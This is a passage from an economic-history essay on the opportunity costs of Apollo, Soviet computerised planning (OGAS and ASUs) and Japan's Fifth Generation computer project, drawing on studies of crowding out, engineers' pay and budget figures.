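Critics objected to Apollo's use of scientists and engineers as much as to its spending. An editorial in The Harvard Crimson (1963), a student newspaper, said that the Moon race diverted "far too many physicists, engineers, and other scientists" from more useful projects, and that solar probes or orbiting laboratories would yield far more knowledge for the same money. In *The Moon-Doggle* (1964), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni also argued that the programme drew scientists away from civilian work, and that the country would gain more from activity close to Earth than from going further out. Etzioni (2008), in *Obama's space*, judged that later events had supported the second argument. But satellites would have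 needed many of the same engineers, so choosing them over the Moon would have done little for civilian industry.

The New Republic's *But What Comes After the Moon?* reported that astronomers had proposed a more specific alternative, a ten-year programme of ground-based instruments that included $68 million for optical telescopes, but were struggling to get the money. NASA had planned to spend $300 million on five astronomical satellites. The first failed in orbit, a loss equal to three years of federal support for ground-based astronomy. At its 1966 budget, NASA spent $68 million about every four days.

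Astronomers had drafted and priced the telescope programme, so it can be used to measure opportunity cost. However, NASA crowded it out only if Congress would otherwise have paid for it. The Crimson's editorial mentioned speculation that NASA had to tie its requests to the Moon race to get them approved at all. If that was true, cancelling Apollo would probably have left scientists with less money in total.

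The budget record does not suggest that NASA's growth came from cuts to other civilian science. Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a history of the lunar missions, says government support for science rose from the early 1950s and again after Sputnik. Funding also rose gradually for the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation, which pay for much of the country's medical and basic research. Budget totals cannot show whether that funding would have risen faster without Apollo.

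In later decades, research more often lost funding to budget cuts than displaced other spending. Fieldhouse and Mertens calculate that the three most recent federal deficit-reduction packages account for 60% of the total fall in federal research spending as a share of GDP. More than a quarter of the spending cuts in those packages came from research budgets. Congress mostly cut defence research and usually protected or increased the rest.

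Private contractors accounted for 90% of NASA's combined workforce in 1965 and universities for only 1.7%, or about 7,000 people. If Apollo caused a shortage of staff, it therefore probably most affected firms that hired the same kinds of engineer as the contractors. But the totals also include clerks and machinists, and they do not show what anyone had done before or would otherwise have done. To test Etzioni's charge, economists have had to look at wages and at what happened to particular places and industries.

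### What NASA's contracts did for manufacturing

Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley studied American manufacturing from 1947 to 1992. NASA chose firms that were already good at the work and might have grown without its contracts. Kantor and Whalley therefore could not simply compare places that won contracts with places that did not, and needed to identify places that were suited to space work before anyone had planned a Moon landing.

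For this they used declassified CIA reports on the Soviet space programme. The reports gave them a list of technologies that spaceflight required, drawn up without reference to what American firms happened to be good at. They then searched American patents from before 1958 for the same scientific terms and scored each industry in each county by how closely its patents matched. Industries with above-average scores had, in effect, been working on the building blocks of spaceflight before the race began. (The dividing line was the median score.)

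Kantor and Whalley then measured how much transport equipment and electronics, the two industries that received almost 90% of NASA's manufacturing contracts, grew after 1958 in high-scoring places. They subtracted the growth of the same industries in low-scoring places, which removes the effect of any national boom in aircraft or electronics. They also subtracted the equivalent gap between high-scoring and low-scoring places in other industries, in case places with this kind of expertise were growing faster for some other reason. The sample covered 86 urban counties and 19 industries. Before 1958 the two groups of places had been growing at about the same rate, which makes the comparison more believable.

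In the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), an interview about the finished paper, Kantor said that employment, output and capital in the space industries of high-scoring places grew by an extra 35 to 50%. The growth did not spread to other industries in the same county or to neighbouring counties. Firms became larger without becoming more productive, and the effects were not much bigger by the early 1990s, when any slow-moving benefits should have appeared.

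*Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025) estimates that each dollar NASA spent raised local output by about 30 cents, a fiscal multiplier of 0.3. Florida State University (2026), where Kantor teaches, gives 0.6 to 0.8 as the usual range for government spending. The NASA estimate is sensitive to how it is calculated, and the paper's 2023 draft put it at 1.6, against a typical 1.8 for comparable local spending. In both versions, NASA's contracts raised output no more than ordinary government purchases would have, and the published abstract describes the economic effects as "only modest".

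A multiplier below one is consistent with crowding out, because a firm that moves its engineers to a NASA contract makes less of something else. It could also result from contractors passing much of the money to suppliers in other counties.

The draft also tracked inventors through the addresses on their patents. Inventors in the space industries moved towards the high-scoring places during and after the race. In Houston, where NASA built its centre for crewed spaceflight, only a tenth of the 6,000 scientists, engineers and administrators came from the area. Losing such people could have slowed manufacturing growth in other regions, while extra trade could have raised it. Kantor and Whalley found a net effect close to zero.

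That makes large regional displacement unlikely. It does not rule out a loss spread evenly across the country, such as higher pay for engineers everywhere, because comparing places cannot reveal a change that affects them all. The calculation also leaves out how the government raised the money. But it covers only contractors and manufacturing, so it misses any gains that spread from universities or NASA's own laboratories, where the research was probably more basic. Kantor and Whalley therefore treated the draft's estimates as a lower bound.

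Kantor thinks spillovers were small because the engineers mostly combined existing ideas and developed them faster. NASA did help advance integrated circuits, digital communications and computer simulation, all of which had uses elsewhere. But a survey of space scientists shortly after the race found that the agency's contribution to most technologies was incremental. The economist Robert Fogel had already doubted in 1966 that such missions would produce much of commercial value.

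Whalley advises judging Apollo by its purpose. This treats the Moon landing as something the country bought, so the test is whether it was worth about $290 billion to Americans, including whatever they gained from beating the Soviet Union.

### Engineers' pay and companies' research

The best evidence for the complaint about scarce scientists is Goolsbee's finding, from wage data for 1968 to 1994, that federal research spending raised their pay. During the Cold War the Pentagon received between half and 70% of federal research money. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* says that most of the money went into higher salaries, but Goolsbee's own summary says only that a significant fraction did. If conventional figures for the increase in research are 30 to 50% too high, as estimated, then roughly a quarter to a third of the apparent increase is really higher pay. That is a serious loss, but most of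 the increase is still real research.

Goolsbee's data are only indirect evidence about Apollo because they begin two years after NASA's budget peaked, covering the programme's decline and the defence build-ups that followed. The shortage of engineers may have been worse in the early 1960s, when the contractors' workforce grew twelvefold in five years.

Evidence on companies' own research spending appears at first to contradict Goolsbee. Using data on industries in many rich countries and on firms in France, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, found that when a government paid for 10% more research in an industry or firm, private research there rose by 5 to 6%. Governments may support industries that are already doing well, or ones that are in trouble, and either would distort a simple comparison. Moretti and colleagues therefore used changes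 in defence research that they could predict from military budgets, which governments usually set for reasons unrelated to an industry's commercial prospects. For example, many countries sharply increased defence research after 2001.

The effect is large in dollar terms because private firms pay for most American research. ITIF (2019), an American technology policy think tank, used a slightly lower estimate of 4.3% from the same study, which still implied that about $70 billion of federal defence research in 2004 led companies to spend a similar sum of their own.

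These figures are good evidence of crowding in within the industries that received the money, but weaker evidence of it across a whole country. If an aircraft maker expands its research by hiring engineers from a farm machinery maker, research rises in one industry and falls in the other. Comparing the two industries would then exaggerate the national gain.

Higher pay can also make crowding out look like crowding in. In *Heart of Darkness*, David and Hall (2000) modelled an economy with a fixed number of researchers, like the example in section 1. In their model, companies always lose researchers when the government spends more, but their research spending can go up or down. It goes up if companies will pay a great deal to keep their remaining researchers. David and Hall expected this mainly in countries where companies already employ most of the researchers.

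The table shows that example, in which the government adds £25 million to the state laboratories' budget, alongside a case in which the firms spend more to keep staff.

| | Researchers in firms | Pay per researcher | Firms' research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the increase | 500 | £100,000 | £50 million |
| Firms hold their budgets | 400 | £125,000 | £50 million |
| Firms pay more to keep staff | 450 | £136,000 | £61 million |

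In the last row, official statistics would record a 23% rise in private research spending, although the firms employ 50 fewer researchers than before. Higher pay could also account for some of the increase that Moretti and colleagues measured. It is unlikely to account for all of it, because they also found that the extra private research raised productivity, which paying the same people more would not do.

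### How the effects change over time

The number of researchers can change over a decade or more. Goolsbee accepts that higher pay attracts people into science, though he considers it a roundabout way to recruit them. David and Hall add that training takes so long that the supply of researchers tends to exceed demand. Programmes such as Apollo pushed up salaries in the relevant fields, but those salaries later fell. When a public programme shrinks, companies can hire the engineers it attracted for less than at its peak. A firm can therefore lose staff to a new programme and still benefit from it ten years later.

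A public research programme may help train people whom companies hire when the programme is cut. Private research then grows as public research shrinks, and an economist looking at the yearly statistics may wrongly conclude that public money had been displacing private money.

The Second World War is the extreme case, in which public research crowded out private research on a very large scale in the short run. The American government moved scientists from company laboratories to military research within months, which David and Hall regard as possible only in an emergency. Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat studied the later effects in places where the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the wartime agency that gave research contracts to firms and universities, had spent heavily. As Fieldhouse and Mertens summarise their work, the contracts strongly influenced which subjects American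 scientists pursued and started technology clusters that lasted long after the war. Gross and Sampat also found that wartime medical research led to more biomedical research through the 1950s and 1960s.

This does not prove that the country gained more than it lost, because a cluster may grow partly by attracting inventors from elsewhere, and redirecting research has an opportunity cost in the subjects that scientists abandon. Peacetime space contracts did not have the same lasting effect, at least on the manufacturers that Kantor and Whalley studied. This may be because NASA's contractors were mostly engineering a product for one customer.

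In another study described by Fieldhouse and Mertens, Babina and colleagues studied 22 American universities between 2001 and 2017. When federal funding for a researcher's field fell sharply, private money partly replaced it. The laboratories then produced more patents, though less influential ones, and fewer publications and high-technology start-ups. Public funding had apparently been displacing some private funding, but the private money paid for different work.

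### Returns to the whole economy

The studies of particular industries and places do not show whether the country as a whole became more productive. Fieldhouse and Mertens, in *The Returns to Government R&D*, tried to answer this with national data since the Second World War. As Clancy explains in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, this is difficult because governments may increase research spending during a recession, and the recession itself affects productivity. Fieldhouse and Mertens therefore read the legislative history of five agencies' research budgets and picked out changes that Congress made for other reasons, such as rivalry with the Soviet Union. They then followed productivity for up to 15 years after each change.

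Public research outside defence had an estimated return of 140 to 210%, meaning that an extra dollar in the country's accumulated stock of this research raised business output by $1.40 to $2.10 a year. That is before allowing for knowledge going out of date, at an assumed rate of 16% a year. Other economists have estimated a much lower return of 55% for private research. National estimates of this kind depend on a limited number of historical episodes, so the exact size deserves less confidence than the direction.

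For defence research, they found no measurable effect on productivity, and the estimates were too imprecise to show whether the effect was positive or negative. A low return would not be surprising, because on average 86% of the defence research budget has gone on developing weapons and only 14% on basic and applied research. If only that 14% has benefits outside defence, and those benefits are as large as those of civilian research, the overall return is about 24%. Secrecy would reduce the return further by slowing the spread of ideas. None of these figures includes the military value of the weapons.

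Fieldhouse and Mertens nevertheless agree with Moretti and colleagues that defence research crowds in private research. Companies can spend more on research without the rest of the economy gaining much from it, and Moretti and colleagues themselves estimated a small effect on productivity.

NASA's returns are harder to judge, because Fieldhouse and Mertens include it among the civilian agencies with high returns, while Kantor and Whalley found almost no benefit beyond the firms that NASA paid. The findings may differ partly because national data include benefits that spread from universities and NASA's own centres, or between distant regions, and partly because the estimated return of 140 to 210% is an average across NASA, medical research, basic science and energy. That average does not show that Apollo itself earned such a high return.

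### Whether the Moon landing is a model for others

Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London, argues in *Mission Economy* (2021) that governments should set ambitious public goals and organise public and private investment around them, with Apollo as her main example. Kantor and Whalley cite her among those who believe that space research had unusually high returns because NASA coordinated it well and the contest with the Soviet Union made scientists work harder. Their results for the contractors do not support that belief, but neither do they weaken the broader case for missions, provided that the goal is worth the money.

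Newer work on public research in general gives her more support. Ciaffi, Deleidi and Mazzucato (2026) estimated how much output rises when governments spend more on research and found that the effect has stayed broadly similar over time. If so, the gains from public research were not limited to the Cold War.

Sceptics reply that the United States had advantages that most countries lack. NASA could choose among Boeing, General Electric, IBM and many other large firms, yet its ten biggest contractors received nearly 70% of its contract spending in 1965. NASA also bought everything it had asked for, so a Moon rocket, unlike Concorde, did not need a commercial customer. Kelsey, the historian who worked on Concorde's archives, regards Britain as the more typical case.

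A guaranteed buyer may also explain some of the crowding in. David and Hall point out that public research in a field can signal that the government intends to promote the technology, which makes firms' own research more profitable. Private research should increase less if the government funds research but doesn't buy the resulting technology.

Evidence from France and other rich countries suggests that crowding in does not require an economy as large as America's, although their defence ministries are reliable buyers too. David and Hall's model is less encouraging for poorer countries. Where the state already employs most researchers, they expect extra public spending to reduce companies' research spending, because the few private employers cannot afford to match the higher pay.

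## Soviet computerised planning, 1963 to 1987

In the Soviet Union the state owned the factories and employed the researchers, so a public computing programme had hardly any private investment to displace and could only take resources from other parts of the state. Soviet leaders wanted computers to help them run an economy in which officials, rather than prices, determined what each factory made and which materials it received.

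Later accounts often confuse two Soviet attempts to computerise economic planning. Viktor Glushkov, a mathematician who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, designed a national computer network for managing the whole economy, later known by its Russian initials, OGAS. In 1970 the leadership refused most of what he asked for. Meanwhile the government paid for thousands of separate automated management systems, or ASUs, in factories, ministries and regional offices. Most of the money went on ASUs, although the largest promises and the most quoted prices were for OGAS.

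### Glushkov's network and its price

In 1959 Anatoly Kitov, a colonel who specialised in military computing, proposed a network of computer centres that would serve the armed forces in wartime and work on economic problems in peacetime, when there was less military data to process. The economic work would have had almost no opportunity cost, because the machines would otherwise have stood idle. The military refused to combine military and economic work at its sites, as Gerovitch recounts in *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union*.

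In May 1963 the party and government ordered plans for a civilian computer network. *The Project for a Nationwide Automated System for Managing the Soviet Economy (OGAS) and the Problems of Its Implementation* (Kuteinikov, 2011), a dissertation that draws on ministry archives, describes the draft that Glushkov's group completed in 1964. Computers in factories would send data to centres in the large industrial cities, which would pass it on to a head centre in Moscow. The scientists expected the network to free up to a million office workers in bookkeeping, planning and supply, who could retrain for production. The network itself would have needed about 300,000 operators, according to the New East Digital Archive.

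Published figures for the cost of OGAS range from 20 billion rubles to "no less than 100 billion". Both go back to memoirs that Glushkov dictated in hospital in January 1982, weeks before he died. He recalled a preliminary budget of 20 billion rubles, with most of the work to be done over three five-year plans. He expected the first five years to cost 5 billion and return more than that, and the whole programme to return at least 100 billion after fifteen years. P2P Foundation's *OGAS*, an online encyclopedia entry, gives 100 billion as the funding he requested, but also reports that he expected a fivefold return. Five times 20 billion is 100 billion, so the entry's figure is almost certainly the promised return rather than the cost.

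Kuteinikov puts the network's cost at 5 billion rubles in the first project and 40 billion in the version that scientists and ministries negotiated in the 1970s. The cost rose because the ministries insisted on keeping their own computer centres alongside the shared ones. The 5 billion may be the same sum as Glushkov's first instalment.

| Billion rubles | What the figure measures | Where it comes from |
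|---|---|---|
| 5 | Network in the first project | Kuteinikov |
| 20 | Whole programme, mostly over fifteen years | Glushkov's memoirs |
| 40 | Network as redesigned in the 1970s | Kuteinikov |
| 100 or more | Promised return after fifteen years | Glushkov's memoirs |

If the government had spread the 20 billion rubles evenly over fifteen years and received the whole 100 billion that Glushkov promised only in the last year, the return would still have been worth more than twice the cost at a 10% discount rate. The case for OGAS therefore depended on whether the gains would appear at all, and Glushkov, who made the forecast, had also designed the system. He told Alexei Kosygin, the prime minister, that the programme would be more complicated than the space and nuclear programmes combined.

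Kosygin had a cheaper option from a group of economists who wanted to give factories more freedom and stronger incentives. Glushkov remembered them telling Kosygin that this would cost only the paper for the decree. *Technology and Decision Making* (Conyngham, 1980) describes OGAS as a technological alternative to those reforms, which the government adopted in 1965 and later abandoned. On this view, the best alternative to a national network was a rule change that needed hardly any computers.

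### The Politburo decides

The government sent Glushkov's draft back for revision in July 1965. The Central Statistical Administration and Gosplan, the state planning agency, each rewrote it to suit themselves, and neither version would have automated economic management. Interest revived after the United States launched ARPANET, the military research network that preceded the internet, in 1969. Glushkov presented his plan to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, on 1 October 1970, according to CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet*.

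According to Glushkov, both Kosygin and the party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, were away that day. Vasily Garbuzov, the finance minister, told the meeting about a poultry farm near Minsk where a computer switched the lights on and off and played music when a hen laid an egg. Egg production had risen, he said, and the country should automate all its poultry farms before considering a national system. Glushkov took this as mockery, but it was also an argument for cheap applications with visible results.

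Glushkov heard two years later that Garbuzov, the finance minister, had privately warned Kosygin that the party would use the new state committee for OGAS to supervise him. If that is true, Garbuzov objected at least as much to a loss of control as to the cost. The story is second-hand and comes from the losing side, but Kuteinikov also identifies rivalry between government departments as the main obstacle. He cautions that the top leaders' motives cannot be established from the available documents.

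The Politburo rejected the new committee and dropped Glushkov's economic models, but kept the idea of a network of computer centres. Design work on OGAS continued for another ten years.

### What the government paid for

The CIA's *Enterprise-Level Computing in the Soviet Economy* (1987), which an outside contractor compiled mainly from Soviet publications, gives the funding for ASUs in each five-year plan.

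| Period | Funding for ASUs (billion rubles) |
|---|---|
| 1966–70 | 1 |
| 1971–75 | 3 to 5, or 3.5 |
| 1976–80 | 6 |
| 1981–85 | 11 (projected) |

The second figure is uncertain because the study prints it as "3-5 billion", which may be a range or a misprint for 3.5. The four periods add up to between 21 and 23 billion rubles. The study also quotes a Soviet estimate of 24.5 billion for all computing in the economy from 1966 to 1985. Both readings fit under that total, so it doesn't show which is correct. That estimate would leave at most 3.5 billion for all other computing over twenty years, which seems too little, so the two sets of figures probably define computing differently.

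On either reading, the government set aside about as much for ASUs over twenty years as Glushkov had wanted for OGAS over fifteen.

By the end of 1985 the country had 8,662 ASUs, more than half of which controlled industrial processes such as chemical production. Only 3,672 were enterprise systems, which handled a factory's planning, supplies and accounts. They covered 8.4% of the roughly 44,000 industrial enterprises but a larger share of production, because about a third of enterprises with more than 500 employees had one. The funding averaged about 2.5 million rubles per ASU.

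The computers were also underused. In 1986 N. Moiseyev, deputy director of the Academy of Sciences' computer centre, said that the country was using its computers at less than 50% despite an acute shortage of them. The head of the new state committee for computing said that the standard Soviet mainframes ran for 11 hours each working day, but that only three or four of those hours were spent on useful calculations.

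### Crowding out without prices

Soviet planners fixed prices and allocated most industrial goods directly, so a favoured programme crowded out other users by receiving goods ahead of them, not by raising interest rates. A factory with money in its account could not get a disk drive unless the supply authorities assigned it one.

Suppose a plant makes 100 disk drives a year, and planners assign 60 to factories and 40 to hospitals. The planners then move 30 of the hospitals' drives to a new programme. The price stays the same and the hospitals keep the money they had set aside, so their accounts show no cut and may even show a surplus. An economist who looked only at spending would find no crowding out, even though the hospitals had lost 30 drives.

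In the early 1950s, two Soviet teams were building rival computers, the BESM and the Strela. The ministry that controlled the supply of storage tubes gave them only to the Strela's team, so the BESM's engineers had to build a slower memory out of tubes of mercury. The BESM was designed to reach 10,000 operations a second, but with the mercury memory it ran at about 2,000, the same speed as the Strela. When storage tubes finally arrived, around the start of 1955, it averaged 8,000. The ministry's decision had therefore held the BESM to about a quarter of that speed for almost two years, a loss that no budget recorded.

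In the 1980s, terminals, large disk drives and the biggest mainframes were still scarce. Rationing made the shortages worse by encouraging hoarding. Computer centres appear to have stockpiled so many disk packs, removable disks for storing data, that the authorities limited how many each could have.

Programmers were scarce too. A declassified CIA memorandum reports that Soviet computers often stood unused for months because nobody could program them. Glushkov's institute needed fifteen people for about two years to set up the system at a single television plant in L'vov (now Lviv, Ukraine). At that rate, the 3,672 enterprise systems would have taken 110,000 person-years of skilled work. The true figure is probably lower, since later installations could copy earlier designs. The engineers who set up these systems could not work on anything else in the meantime.

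Telephone lines were the third bottleneck. Most data travelled over the ordinary telephone and telegraph networks, and many of the factories with a direct link to their ministry used expensive dedicated lines. When a ministry reserved a line for a computer, nobody could use it for calls.

### Whether other public services lost out

In rubles, the programme was too small to have taken much from other state spending. Official Soviet statistics put government spending in 1980 at just under 300 billion rubles. Funding for ASUs averaged 1.2 billion a year from 1976 to 1980, or about 0.4% of the 1980 total. Even the 2.2 billion a year projected for the early 1980s was less than 1% of that total, whereas NASA received 4.4% of American federal spending at its height. This comparison somewhat understates the Soviet programme's relative size, because the Soviet budget also paid for much of what private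 companies pay for elsewhere.

Computers were much scarcer than rubles, and public services had few of them. Hospitals, schools and farms relied on the Central Statistical Administration for computing. In 1982 it served about 91,000 organisations and processed only 13% of their information on a computer. In Lithuania in 1979, its offices had 16 computers, 254 sets of punch-card machines and around 4,000 desk calculators. This pattern is consistent with a programme that gave factories and ministries first claim on new machines, but the evidence is only circumstantial without a planning order that took computers away from a hospital or school.

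The clearest alternative use of the money was small computers. Moiseyev complained that institutions which needed a small computer worth 10,000 to 15,000 rubles had to rent time on a mainframe instead, for tens of thousands of rubles a year. The average cost of one ASU would have paid for at least 160 such machines. But Soviet industry did not make nearly enough of them, so planners would also have had to move factories and chip supplies from large computers to small ones years earlier.

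### What the L'vov television plant gained

The L'vov plant, where Glushkov's team started work in 1965, had one of the best enterprise systems in the country. The designers wanted to reduce the time workers lost waiting for parts, so they built a system that tracked production and timed deliveries to the minute. But planners outside the plant scheduled its supplies only to within three or four months. According to the CIA's study, lost working time barely changed.

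If the plant ran out of picture tubes, the computer could report the shortage within minutes, but a Soviet manager generally could not order more from whichever supplier could deliver first, as a Western manager would have. Planners arranged the deliveries and fixed how much stock a factory could hold. The plant could reschedule work around the missing tubes, but its official targets for the year would stay the same, and bonuses depended on meeting them.

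The computer did not help much with ordering either. Soviet factories had to request metals 125 days before the start of the year and other materials 45 days before, but most learned what they had to produce only about a month before. The computer therefore calculated orders by multiplying the exact quantity of material per product by a guess at the number of products.

Managers also had good reasons to keep accurate data out of the system. Because deliveries were unreliable, they asked for more than they needed and hoarded what they got. They hid spare capacity so planners would not raise their targets, and after a bad month they sometimes counted output from the next. An integrated system would have exposed all of this to the ministry. In *An Interview with Benjamin Peters*, published by the scholarly association ASEEES, the historian says Soviet technocrats struggled to account for such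 informal behaviour.

Plants did not necessarily benefit from reporting their needs honestly. The Barnaul Radio Factory, another plant with a well-known system, sent its ministry accurate computer calculations of the supplies it needed, but the ministry still cut its requests.

Some users did gain from computer planning. Barnaul reportedly used it to raise production by 7%. Unlike the L'vov plant, trawler captains could act on the computer's results. The fishing ministry let them choose plans that were 3 to 4% better than the traditional ones, although 7 to 8% worse than the best the computer could find.

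### Savings on paper

Official publications claimed much larger benefits. In 1983 a group of Soviet experts, working from a survey of 103 enterprises, concluded that computerised production control could cut waste by 7.35% and workshop costs by 7%. Others wrote that it could reduce production losses by 50 to 60%. Nikolai Fedorenko, who ran the Central Economic Mathematical Institute in Moscow and was a leading advocate of automated management systems (ASUs), said that computer optimisation lowered unit costs by 5 to 7% and capital spending by 8 to 10%.

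The CIA's study judged the evidence inconclusive. The 1983 experts had estimated what was possible rather than measuring what factories achieved. Most of the evidence for real gains came from formal calculations of "economic effectiveness", which the study considered problematic at best and deliberate distortions at worst. Ministries and design institutes wanted to show as many successes as they could, and the official count of systems probably included some that barely worked.

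The systems' daily work also makes large savings unlikely. In the 1970s, between 40 and 50% of their calculations were for accounting, and most of their reports repeated what clerks had produced before. Some enterprises saved labour, but others found that partial automation complicated the work and increased the labour needed. Researchers wrote 22 planning models for the construction industry, and builders were using two of them a decade later.

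Even an honest figure for savings in rubles would be hard to interpret. Planners set the price of steel, so steel priced at 1,000 rubles was not necessarily worth that much to another user. A real saving could also worsen a factory's performance figures. When one institute calculated how to use less metal in pipes, the pipe makers' figures got worse and their customers did not get the mix of pipes they needed.

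Figures for computer use had a similar flaw. Officials judged computer centres by how many hours a day the machines ran, which gave staff a reason to run jobs that nobody needed. The average at the large shared centres rose from about 15 hours in 1984 to 21 in 1985, but this does not show how much of the extra work was useful. Kuteinikov reports that the main centres produced an average gain of about 2 million rubles each, a figure that deserves the same caution if it came from official calculations.

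### The case that the state spent too little

The CIA's study attributed the slow progress in connecting computers partly to poor telephone technology and a lack of investment in it. The government may therefore have paid for thousands of isolated systems while underfunding the network that could have made them useful.

Construction of the main computer centres started only in the late 1970s. The design called for 200 by 1990, and Kuteinikov counts 21 by 1985. The shared centres had about 30 regular customers each, so the country would have needed 20,000 of them to serve the 600,000 organisations that officials thought needed computing. Two Soviet researchers estimated that each centre should be able to do 100 million operations a second, but the one in Tula could do only 800,000. Computers in Moscow, Riga, Kiev, Tashkent and Tomsk exchanged data in December 1978, nine years after ARPANET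 started.

ARPANET was also a government project. In *How Not to Network a Nation*, Peters credits its success to well-managed state subsidies and collaborative research, and blames the Soviet failure on institutions that competed with one another. This suggests that a larger budget would not have been enough while each ministry wanted its own system.

The experience of the shared centres supports him. Factories did not want to keep their raw data on another organisation's computer. Until at least 1981 they had to pay for outside computing from their administrative budgets, which the plan required them to cut. The centre in Tallinn charged 90 to 135 rubles an hour, even if the customer spent most of that time typing in data. More money would have bought faster machines and better lines, but factories would still have had these reasons to stay away.

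ARPANET was much less demanding for its users, since scientists could exchange files with other universities without revealing hidden stocks to a ministry. A similar network for Soviet research institutes might have been a better use of some of the ASU money than more factory systems, though it would not have managed the economy as Glushkov wanted.

The government approved an outline design for OGAS in 1980, after seventeen years of drafting. By then personal computers were spreading in the West, and they soon made a network of large shared centres look out of date. A redesign would have cost more money as the economy was sliding into crisis. In June 1987 a new law replaced factories' compulsory plan targets with state orders and let them sell anything they made beyond those orders, which left much less of a national plan to calculate by computer.

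## Japan's Fifth Generation computer project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) started a project to build computers that could reason from stored knowledge. It spent about ¥54 billion over eleven years, and the machines were a commercial failure. The sum was small compared with the cost of Apollo, and Britain had spent many times more on Concorde, so any serious opportunity cost would lie more in people and ideas than in money. The ministry may have kept good engineers from other work, or drawn Japanese research away from methods that later worked better.

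### Computing by proof

By 1979 the ministry thought that Japanese computer makers, after years of effort, had caught up with their foreign rivals. It asked a committee of academics, government researchers and company engineers to plan a computer more advanced than any abroad. Engineers grouped earlier computers into four generations by their parts, from vacuum tubes to very large-scale integrated (VLSI) chips, which pack huge numbers of transistors onto a piece of silicon. The fifth generation would also work on a different principle, called logic programming.

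In logic programming, the programmer writes down facts and rules instead of a list of steps, and the computer searches for a proof. Suppose the facts are that Aiko is Ken's mother and Haru is Aiko's father, and the rule is that a parent's parent is a grandparent. When asked for Ken's grandparents, the computer finds a parent of Ken, then a parent of that parent, which proves that Haru is a grandparent. Engineers count such steps as logical inferences, and a typical workstation of the early 1980s performed about 100,000 a second.

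Many of these searches can run at the same time. If the computer also has a record of Ken's father, one processor can follow the mother's line while another follows the father's. According to David Kahaner's *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (1993), the committee wanted a prototype with 1,000 processors that made between 100 million and 1 billion inferences a second. Kahaner reported on Japanese computing for the US Office of Naval Research and took most of his summary from Koichi Furukawa, who had helped plan the project.

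The ministry and the computer companies set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) to do the work. Its researchers began with Prolog, an existing logic language, but found that it could not coordinate many processors. One researcher, Kazunori Ueda, designed a simpler language that could, and the institute based its own language, KL1, on it. Furukawa considered this the project's most important achievement.

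The drawback of this change is that when several rules or facts fit, a KL1 program commits to one and discards the others. In the example, it might follow the mother's line and never go back to the father's. Programmers could write out the full search themselves, but saving them that work had been one of the main attractions of logic programming.

### How ordinary computers overtook it

The institute and its industrial partners built five models of parallel machine with more than 1,000 processors in total. The ministry's evaluation committee (1993) reported in *Fifth Generation Computer Project Final Evaluation Report* that the largest had 512 processors and a peak speed of 156 million inferences a second, about 100 times that of a large general-purpose computer. The planners had wanted about twice as many processors, and their target range for speed started at 100 million inferences a second.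 The committee treated 100 million as the original target and wrote that the machine had far exceeded it.

The project produced some impressive software. A theorem prover ran more than 200 times faster on 256 processors than on one, and solved some open problems in group theory, a branch of algebra. Another program suggested how laws and past judgments might apply to a new criminal case. But the project did not produce the speech and image systems in its original plan. Its researchers wanted to treat speech and pictures as knowledge rather than as numerical data, but found that this required an enormous store of background knowledge. From the middle of the project, they concentrated on written language. Speech recognition later improved mainly through systems that treated sound as numerical data and learned patterns from large collections of recordings.

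Specialised computers also had high design costs per machine because they sold in small numbers. Suppose that a new processor costs ¥2 billion to design. A maker that sells 200 has to recover ¥10 million on each, while one that sells a million has to recover only ¥2,000. Makers of ordinary chips could therefore afford to redesign them often, and the chips got faster so quickly that workstations from companies such as Sun Microsystems soon outperformed the institute's own.

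The specialised hardware also limited who could use the results. The institute gave its software away, but outsiders needed one of its machines to run the large programs. In 1993 the ministry started a two-year follow-on project to move the software onto standard computers running the Unix operating system. By then AI researchers had other methods to choose from, including neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written rules.

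### What it cost, and the wrong figures

Kahaner gives the budget for each stage, and the ministry paid all of it. These sums are rounded. The last row is the total to 1994, just under ¥57 billion, minus the exact total to 1992, ¥54.15 billion.

| Fiscal years | Main work | Total (¥ billion) | Average per year (¥ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982–84 | Basic technology | 8 | 2.7 |
| 1985–88 | Small and medium-sized subsystems | 22 | 5.5 |
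| 1989–91 | Full prototype | 21 | 7.0 |
| 1992 | Evaluation and improvement | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 1993–94 | Follow-on project | Under 3 | About 1.4 |

*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) converts the ¥54.15 billion to $416.5 million. Another common figure is $320 million for the full ¥57 billion. The first conversion uses an exchange rate of about ¥130 to the dollar, and the second about ¥178. The figures in yen are more reliable because the yen roughly doubled in value against the dollar during the project.

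Some published figures are wrong. One widely copied line puts spending in 1991, the most expensive year, at ¥7.2 million, but the correct figure is ¥7.2 billion. Many histories of AI say that Japan set aside $850 million in 1981, which is about twice what the ministry spent. The ministry had not set aside that money, because it had to negotiate each year's budget with the Ministry of Finance. Tech Monitor, a trade news site, reported a plan to spend about $240 million between 1989 and 1992. Actual spending in those years was ¥24.6 billion, or about $190 million at Ishikawa's exchange rate.

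A heading in Asia Business Daily's *1980s Japan 5th Generation Computer Project* refers to "hundreds of billions" without naming a currency. The figure is about right in South Korean won, the newspaper's home currency, but several times too high in yen. The article also says thousands of researchers joined the project, whereas Ishikawa counts around 100 young engineers.

Ishikawa's count is probably too low for the whole project. Dividing the budget by 100 people over eleven years gives ¥49 million per person per year, several times what an engineer cost. Much of the money must have gone to equipment and company staff who built machines under contract. But even if the peak year's entire ¥7.2 billion had gone to engineers at ¥10 million each, it would have paid for only 720.

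The project was tiny compared with the industry's research spending. Japan's makers of electronics and communications equipment spent ¥2,150 billion on research in 1990, about 300 times the project's spending in its peak year. IBM alone spent the equivalent of ¥370 billion in 1982, nearly seven times what the ministry spent on the project in eleven years. These comparisons come from *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research* (Odagiri et al., 1997). Japan's main national budget was about ¥70 trillion in 1991, so the project took roughly 0.01% of it, a far smaller share than NASA's at its height.

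### Engineers on loan

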